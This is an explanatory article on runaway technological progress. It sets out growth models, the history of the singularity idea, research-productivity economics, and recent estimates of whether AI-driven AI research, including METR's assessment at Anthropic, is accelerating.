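# Which technologies could set off runaway technological progress, and how such forecasts are tested

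## What is rapid technological acceleration, and which technologies might cause it?

Technological acceleration is a rise in the proportional growth rate of technology, so that each doubling of what people can do takes less time than the one before. Since the 1950s, various mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that some invention could cause an extreme form of it by speeding up research, so that each advance would hasten the next. The result is usually called the technological singularity. The version in which machines (or improved people) do the inventing is called an "intelligence explosion".

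The technologies most often named as possible triggers are artificial intelligence (AI), factories that build copies of themselves, genetic engineering of human intelligence, whole brain emulation (running a particular brain's activity on a computer from a detailed scan), brain–computer interfaces and quantum computers. They are listed for different reasons, which causes some of the confusion in the subject, and the word "acceleration" causes more.

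### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when each increase is proportional to the size already reached. The standard example, which Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* uses, is a bank account that earns 1% a year. At 1% the balance doubles about every 70 years, at 7% about every ten, and in either case the doubling time never changes. Here is a technology that starts at a level of 1 and doubles every ten years:

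| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

To anyone living through it this already feels like speeding up, since the first decade adds one unit and the fifth adds sixteen. The growth rate, though, is the same 7% throughout. Acceleration in the strict sense means that the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the second a half of ten, the third a third of ten, and so on:

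| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

This curve eventually outgrows any exponential. By about year 50 it has doubled 83 times, to a level near 10²⁵, while the steady exponential has reached 32. Yet its value is finite at every date, because the sum of the waiting times, 10 + 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + …, grows without limit.

Now let each doubling take half as long as the last:

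| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

These waiting times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, add up to 20, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. The formula for the curve, 20 ÷ (20 − year), has no value at that date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so a forecaster whose model produces such a curve knows that the model must fail before year 20, but not what happens instead.

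The three cases differ in how the growth rate depends on the level. In the exponential case the growth rate is constant. In the second case it rises roughly with the number of doublings so far, and in the third it rises in proportion to the level. The twentieth doubling takes half a year on the second curve and about ten minutes on the third. But both curves pass through 1, 2 and 4 at years 0, 10 and 15, so an observer at year 15 with only those three figures could not tell which curve the world was on.

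In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that people have neglected the middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite at any finite date. He finds a true singularity harder to get than recent models borrowed from economics suggest, because it requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. In this loop, a technology's output becomes an input to improving that technology.

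Few people who write about "the singularity" mean the third curve. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, notes that the word has been used for exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic progress (the second and third tables are examples of the last two). The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word, wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large, and that the rupture would appear only to unaided humans. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity" and described the change as part of "one crazy exponential", which is not a singularity by the definitions above.

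Kurzweil's best-known number is similarly ambiguous. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, so that the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the 2000 pace, the total is 20,460 years. But that is steady exponential growth, as in the first table. Only his further claim that the doubling time is itself shrinking describes acceleration in the strict sense.

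### Why one fast technology is not enough

Kurzweil's data for that further claim are about computers. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The plot curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. If the figures are right, the doubling time shrank over most of a century.

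It also involves only one technology. Drug trials and bridge-building did not speed up nearly as much, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with ten spent on calculation and ninety on growing cells, waiting for parts and discussing results. If the calculation became a million times faster, the project would still take ninety days. Researchers would get a one-time increase of about 11% in the number of projects they complete each year, and another million-fold gain in computing speed would add almost nothing. The slow remaining work is a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process no matter how plentiful the other inputs are.

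So a claim about progress in general must also explain how gains in the fast technology feed back into research as a whole. Kurzweil proposed two ways this happens. Engineers use the methods of one stage to build the next, and people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The second effect is surely real, but it depends on a growing supply of money and staff from outside. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the growth rate keeps rising while people, money and other outside inputs stay fixed. That depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews the mathematical models and concludes that even small increasing returns (more than twice the output from twice the input) tend to produce radical growth. This result about models leaves open whether the real world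 has increasing returns of the right sort.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who firmly believed a singularity was coming, also described how a powerful technology could fail to produce one. In a scenario from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), hardware becomes very powerful but then levels off because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and nothing ever "wakes up". Vinge thought people of the time would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be an end of progress.

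### Where the list of candidates came from

The oldest candidate is a machine that designs machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, gives a timeline of early ideas in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and the British statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism of an explosion by 1959. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, outlined a sequence of machines, starting with one that could in principle learn as much as a small lizard can. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, and one with the infant Newton's potential would cost only slightly more than that. People would then educate this last machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much cheaper one. At that point, he wrote, science would develop explosively,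 by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

The widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the principles of its successors because machines would choose them.

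Good's argument has a gap, because a machine's surpassing humans at design does not settle how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. In *SRG 4*, an online reading-group session on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant replaced "machine" with "person" throughout Good's passage, so that the first ultraintelligent person becomes the last invention that people need ever make, and asked whether the argument still worked. Another replied that a wasp could far exceed every other wasp in all intellectual endeavours and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a cleverer wasp.

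Good also wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie with "specially bred men and women". He added that the ceiling might last only until these artificially bred geniuses worked on the problem. He thought a ceiling unlikely, so he treated breeding as a fallback. His scheme doesn't include brain-computer interfaces, copied brains or self-copying factories.

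Vinge widened the field in 1993. He named four means by which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces so intimate that one could reasonably count the user as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the natural human intellect.

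Vinge links them through an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, because it tests changes in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster than we do would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably easier than building pure AI, since evolution has already done the hardest development work in humans.

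Vinge deliberately excluded technologies that bring abundance without greater intelligence. He considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A factory that copies itself would therefore not qualify, however fast it spread. His list of four technologies also has no separate entry for brain emulation.

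Kurzweil let the material technologies back in. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), written for The Futurist, he described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let people reprogram their biology. Nanotechnology, engineering with working parts smaller than 100 nanometres, would let them rebuild bodies, brains and ordinary goods molecule by molecule. By "robotics" he meant chiefly AI in all its forms, and he ranked it the most powerful of the three. Self-copying enters through the middle term: Kurzweil regarded tiny structures able to assemble other similar structures as an essential step before nanotechnology could deliver on its promise. Brain–computer interfaces and brain scanning are there as well, as jobs for microscopic robots in the bloodstream, though neither counts as a revolution in its own right. The three also feed one another, since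 AI could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology while nanotechnology supplied AI with hardware and detailed scans of the brain. (He expected nanotechnology to come first, by a few years.)

A 2002 report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce has a list that overlaps with this one but served a different purpose. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, covers nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It argues that these four fields were merging because all of them had begun to work with matter and information at the same tiny scale, so tools from one would help solve problems in the others. Brain–machine interfaces fit this programme. But the goal was better human performance, and the report's case for research across disciplines does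 not imply that doubling times will fall sharply.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) returns to intelligence alone, with five paths to an intellect far above the human level: AI, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Emulation is now a separate path, and nanotechnology is no longer included. According to the summary in *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, while interfaces seemed unlikely to produce superintelligence.

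*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom's article for The Conversation, gives a second list of five, which is easy to confuse with the first. Three are approaches to AI, one modelled loosely on the brain, one derived from mathematics and one relying on brute computing force. The fourth is brain emulation. The fifth is to enhance human cognition first, through genetic engineering and better institutions, and let the smarter humans build the machines. The list leaves out brain-computer interfaces. Bostrom expected enhancement to lead machines to overtake us sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

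Vinge and Bostrom each list several paths to superhuman intelligence and reason that, with so many, at least one will probably succeed. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the paths can fail independently. By Vinge's own account, three of his four depend in large part on better computer hardware, so a single stall in hardware would delay all three. A sceptic in the reading group made the same complaint about Bostrom's five, arguing that they are not independent and that only the digital ones seem to have much room to improve beyond the human level.

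None of these lists has a separate entry for quantum computing. It entered popular lists through forecasts about hardware. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and a new kind of computing to take over, as had happened four times before. Popular writers often name the quantum computer as that successor, but it fits the role poorly because it doesn't offer the general increase in speed that Kurzweil plotted. It uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations, such as factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. For many other calculations, nobody knows of a comparable gain. Nor does a quantum computer think better than the people who program it. It would accelerate progress only if the particular calculations it is good at were holding research back.

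## What must a technology do to keep progress accelerating?

Any of the other candidates could also speed up one kind of work without accelerating research as a whole. Economists mostly distinguish the two cases with a model of research that Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Jones built it to explain ordinary growth in industrial countries, but it also helps with the gap in Good's argument because it gives a condition under which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

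### Jones's model of research

Take any technology whose level, A, can be written as a number, such as the density of computer chips or the yield of a wheat field. Each year research adds something to A. In Jones's model the size of the addition depends on the research effort, L (at first simply the number of researchers), and on the level that earlier research has already reached. The central equation, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets it out, is:

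yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponents matter more. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1%.

The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the yearly improvement by 62%.

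The other effect, β, is "fishing out", in which people find the easy ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI. Developers got large gains by removing duplicated text from their training data and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, but no one can make either discovery again.

Now hold the research effort fixed, raise A by 1%, and see what happens to the yearly improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three regimes:

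- If the improvement rises by less than 1%, it lags behind the level, so the growth rate falls. Progress fizzles out, in the sense that each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If it rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.
- If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate climbs as the technology improves. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

With a fixed staff and β above zero, Jones's model is always in the first regime. Yet technology grew fairly steadily through the twentieth century, which Jones explained by growth in the research workforce. For technological growth to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort has to equal β times the growth rate of technology. If λ is 1 and β is 2, a research staff that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year, which starts to fade once the staff stops growing. Jones therefore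 concluded that long-run growth depends on outside factors such as population growth.

### Loop strength

The picture changes if the technology itself supplies research effort. Suppose software does the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and A is the software's efficiency. Doubling A then doubles the amount of research labour as well. The exponent on A rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Fishing out still happens, but the supply of researchers may now outrun it. (Economies can also build up machine researchers by reinvesting their output, which they can't do with people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives explosive growth from that difference.)

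Suppose each doubling of a technology needs 2^b times as much research effort as the doubling before it, and each doubling also multiplies the effort available per month by 2^e. The time a doubling takes is the effort needed divided by the effort available per month, so each doubling takes 2^(b−e) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates when e is greater than b. The ratio e/b, called the loop strength, compares the growth in available research effort from one doubling to the next with the growth in effort needed. In Jones's notation, b is β if there is no stepping on toes.

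Let the first doubling take 12 months. The table gives the months that have passed by the end of various doublings.

| Doublings completed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, e = 1.2 (loop strength 1.2) | 12 | 46 | 70 | 87 | 91 |
| b = 1, e = 1 (loop strength 1) | 12 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| b = 1.2, e = 1 (loop strength 0.83) | 12 | 81 | 242 | 1,211 | 5,084 |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before: 12 months, then 10.4, then 9.1. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, which is less than eight years. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes longer than the one before (12 months, then 13.8, then 15.8), and the thirtieth ends after 424 years.

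The technology in the bottom row improves a thousandfold in twenty years, but this isn't an explosion. It wouldn't become one even if machines did all the research, which is the objection Cunningham and colleagues make to Good. The rows also show that small measurement errors can greatly change a forecast. If b is 1 and e is really 0.9, a forecaster who puts e at 1.2 would predict a singularity in 93 months when none would occur.

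### Why the curve never reaches infinity

The 93 months come from a formula in which a doubling can take a day, then an hour, then a second. Real rounds of improvement involve building and testing things, so the time each round takes almost certainly has a minimum, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues.

Suppose each round brings one doubling and no round can take less than three months. The loop in the top row reaches that minimum at its eleventh doubling, after about six years. From then on the technology doubles every three months, so its growth is very fast but only exponential. At month 93, when the formula gives an infinite level, the technology has doubled 17 times and stands at about 131,000 times its starting level.

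According to Ord, AI's feedback loops vary greatly in how long they take to complete. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips would take decades. The shortest loops help little, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good, and the possible improvements would soon run out.

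Progress also slows as a technology approaches its ceiling, giving the growth curve an S shape. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a component already running at half its maximum efficiency can only double in efficiency. Ord also lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information contained in the available data as ceilings. The threshold can still be useful if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, because a model that wrongly predicts infinite growth may still describe most of the climb better than an exponential would.

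### How fast does research get harder?

Whether a loop exceeds the threshold depends partly on b, which can be estimated from measurements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with research results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law: doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020), a blog by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, quotes the paper's finding that chip researchers' productivity has fallen by 7% a year. At one doubling every two years, each doubling has needed about 15% more effort than the last, which makes b roughly 0.2.

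The researchers behind those doublings designed chips with ever faster computers, but the industry still had to keep hiring. So any help that faster chips gave to chip design was not enough to produce the next doubling without more hiring.

Crops and medicine follow the same pattern. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) summarises the finding that research spending has to keep rising just to keep major crop yields improving. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research effort must double every 13 years to hold the pace of overall growth constant. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes an economy-wide β of 3 from the same research, which means that each doubling of the stock of ideas needs eight times the effort of the last.

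Technologies should be compared by loop strength, because the size of b depends on what one chooses to double. Doubling chip density is much more ordinary than doubling everything an economy knows, so b values of 0.2 and 3 don't show that chips are fifteen times more promising than everything else. Changing the units multiplies e and b by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Tadepalli makes the equivalent point about his own model, in which technology has no natural units but the ratios can be estimated directly.

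### Inventions that help people invent

Many technologies have raised research effort in the broad sense that matters here. Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it and it prompts further inventions, as electricity did. They call a tool that makes research itself more productive an "invention in the methods of inventing". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) applies both terms to AI as if they meant the same thing, but a technology can be one without being the other. The shipping container transformed trade but did little for laboratories, and the electron microscope is useful to researchers but to few businesses outside research.

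A technology contributes to a feedback loop only by helping research, and that help can reach fields far from where it began. Bazzichi and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first pictures were blurred by a fault in its mirror. Scientists sharpened them with existing mathematical methods, which doctors later adopted for early screening.

Electric power, engines, transistors and the internet were general-purpose technologies, and many such inventions also automated part of research. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes an essay in which Jones observes that income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and that none of these inventions seems to have changed that rate. The blog suggests that perhaps it took all of them to keep growth from falling below 2%. This fits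 the evidence that ideas get harder to find better than the view that better tools do nothing for the pace of discovery. In the terms used here, e has been well above zero but no higher than b.

### Weak links

Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that e has not been higher because research, like production, is a chain of tasks with bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones reached a similar view in a 2019 paper on AI and growth, written with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. The abstract, on his page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, says the constraint is whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

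Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one still leaves total output finite. Suppose some group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs and machines become infinitely good at it. Output then rises by a factor of

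(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. If machines took over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

These results are surprisingly small, and they depend heavily on σ. At σ = 0.75, the same takeover of cognitive work more than triples output. Jones and Tonetti favour 0.3 for the economy, and Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so people replaced by machines do not move to the remaining tasks.

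Long-run growth depends on whether there are some tasks that machines can never do. If machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, output rises about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

Most people who expect an explosion accept that weak links exist, but argue that automation can remove them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), growth goes to infinity once automation in production and research passes a certain level. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

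Tadepalli's model shows most clearly what "fast enough" means. Some research tasks always remain for people, but their share shrinks as the technology improves. Suppose the machines' tasks are no longer a bottleneck and the share left to people halves. Each remaining task then gets twice as many people, which doubles the research they can support. Having fewer slow tasks doubles it again if σ is one half. Halving the human share therefore quadruples the maximum research output without adding researchers. For progress to accelerate, both this maximum and the supply of machine labour must grow faster than research gets harder. Growth in one can't make up for a lack of growth in the other, because human tasks limit research if only machine labour grows, and machine tasks limit it if a fixed supply of machines has to cover more and more of them.

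Jones and Tonetti don't really dispute this. In their own model, automation speeds up further automation, and growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. So the disagreement is mainly about how fast the hard tasks will be automated, and success with the easy ones is poor evidence of that. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which a loop passes the threshold while AI improves one part of a process, then drops back below it when the neglected part comes to account for most of the cost. Tadepalli's condition covers only the replacement of human thinking by machine thinking.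 It leaves out a shortage of computers to run experiments on, and would be even less informative about a field that has to wait for plants to grow.

### Five questions for any candidate

1. **Which research input does it raise?** It might be the number of researchers, their ability, their speed, their instruments or their budget. Jones's L lumps these together, which has an odd consequence that Tadepalli points out: some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, a technology that multiplies ordinary researchers can't stand in for one that produces exceptional ones.

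2. **By how much?** A feedback loop usually has several links, and Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. If a 1% better chip makes software 0.5% better, and 1% better software makes chip designers 0.6% more productive, the whole loop returns 0.3%. One weak link is enough to ruin it. The result then has to be set against how much harder the next improvement is.

3. **How long does a round take?** A technology that doubles human research ability every generation of 25 years has gone round only four times in a century. That is a sixteenfold gain, equivalent to 2.8% a year. A loop that adds just 1% but takes a month gives nearly 13% a year.

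4. **How cheaply can people copy the gain?** Any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up, a property that economists call nonrivalry and that Jones treats as the source of increasing returns. A better program spreads at almost no cost beyond the computers it runs on, whereas a better-educated person takes decades to raise and a better machine needs materials. Cheap copies have a drawback too, since a million identical researchers may all have the same idea. Bazzichi and colleagues report a milder form of this worry, that scientists who use similar AI tools will converge on similar work.

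5. **What is the bottleneck?** Some step will limit research after the technology has done its part, whether that is human judgement, a clinical trial or the supply of electricity. What matters most is whether the technology can also speed up that step, or only makes the queue in front of it longer.

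## Can AI that improves AI sustain an acceleration?

AI research can form a feedback loop because its product can do the research. A company that has trained a better model can run thousands of copies of it to work on the next one. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though people use the term loosely. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the widest definition covers almost every technology in history, while the narrowest covers only a system that has fully automated its own development. They ask instead about loop strength, which is how much each improvement in one generation of models improves the next.

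AI can improve AI through software. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model helps find better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count as software everything that developers can change without new chips: the neural network's architecture, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding (ordinary programs around the model that let it use tools and work through long tasks). Software progress has been fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

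### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to three factors, which have to multiply to more than 1:

1. the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%;
2. the response of research effort to capability, or how much a better model adds to the research that gets done;
3. the response of capability to efficiency, or how much better a model becomes when its developers get more out of the same chips.

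One estimate measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that leading companies devote to research. The return to research, meaning the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of these inputs, is therefore about 1.

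If efficiency triples and models gain their seven points, research effort must also triple for efficiency to triple again just as quickly. With staff and chips fixed, the better models must supply the whole increase, or about 15% more research effort per point. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic. So the loop would sustain itself if switching from the older model to the newer one made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

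Nobody has measured how much each point adds to engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown conclusively that AI sped engineers up. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only 1.9-fold, and the loop strength is a little under 0.6.

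The 9% may well be too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. Research also requires computing power, and making engineers faster doesn't supply more of it. But the 9% is an average over a period that began with almost no benefit, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. If the last four of the 16 points brought one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain, they added 19% each, and the loop would already be past the threshold.

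The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small-scale training, to tenfold, for everything developers do to a model. If research effort triples each year while efficiency rises tenfold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold, the threshold is 18%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop appears to be strengthening but is not yet self-sustaining. The latter conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year.

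### Why the estimates differ

Eth and Davidson reached a more explosive conclusion by assuming that AI systems already do all AI research. Research effort then doubles whenever software efficiency does, and whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. They compared the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers, and found that software probably improves faster than effort grows. They estimate that the return is between 1 and 4. At 4, each doubling of efficiency takes 60% as long as the one before. They conclude that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power.

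Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 is at the bottom of that range, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With full automation, the other two factors multiply to about 1, where today they come to less than 0.6. A loop that is too weak now could therefore reach the threshold once machines take over the remaining work. Whether it would go past the threshold depends on the return to research, and estimates of that lie on both sides of 1. Tadepalli collects several of them:

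| Software studied | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1–4 |
| AI models on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

By Tadepalli's own figure, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. His model also requires machines to take over human research tasks fast enough, a condition that looks easier to meet. He infers the pace from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and under his assumptions about how research divides into long and short tasks, each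 doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49% of cases, though he warns that this isn't a probability. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects AI to improve very fast. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but in their own calibration the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Since the model is the same, the difference between the estimates must come mainly from the inputs.

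A loop five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If the other two factors keep the values Cunningham and colleagues give them, each point on the index then adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Research budgets can lead to the same figures. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from 2023 data that one extra point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. The resulting increase in total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those copies. If that share is a tenth, a point adds 1.5% to 3%, as in Naam's weak loop. If it is half, the upper estimate of 30% more copies adds 15%, which is the threshold.

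The answer therefore depends heavily on whether one believes engineers' accounts of their own productivity or infers the value of AI from what companies spend on it. Companies don't publish what share of their spending goes to AI, but it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the portion of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

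Naam also doubts that full automation would cause a runaway. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. For a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 to hold in Eth and Davidson's case, though, the return to research would have to be below every range in the table, unless experiments are scarce rather than researchers. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

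### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a team into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use.

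METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

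A company can also speed up by buying more chips, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. AI working on its own does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

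Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it withheld more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. There is a published analysis behind the doubling, but the 80% figure is based on METR's judgement.

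Even a well-established doubling would not prove that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power were not constant, and comparing two periods cannot distinguish a single jump from a continuing climb. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models are evidence against that explanation, because adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

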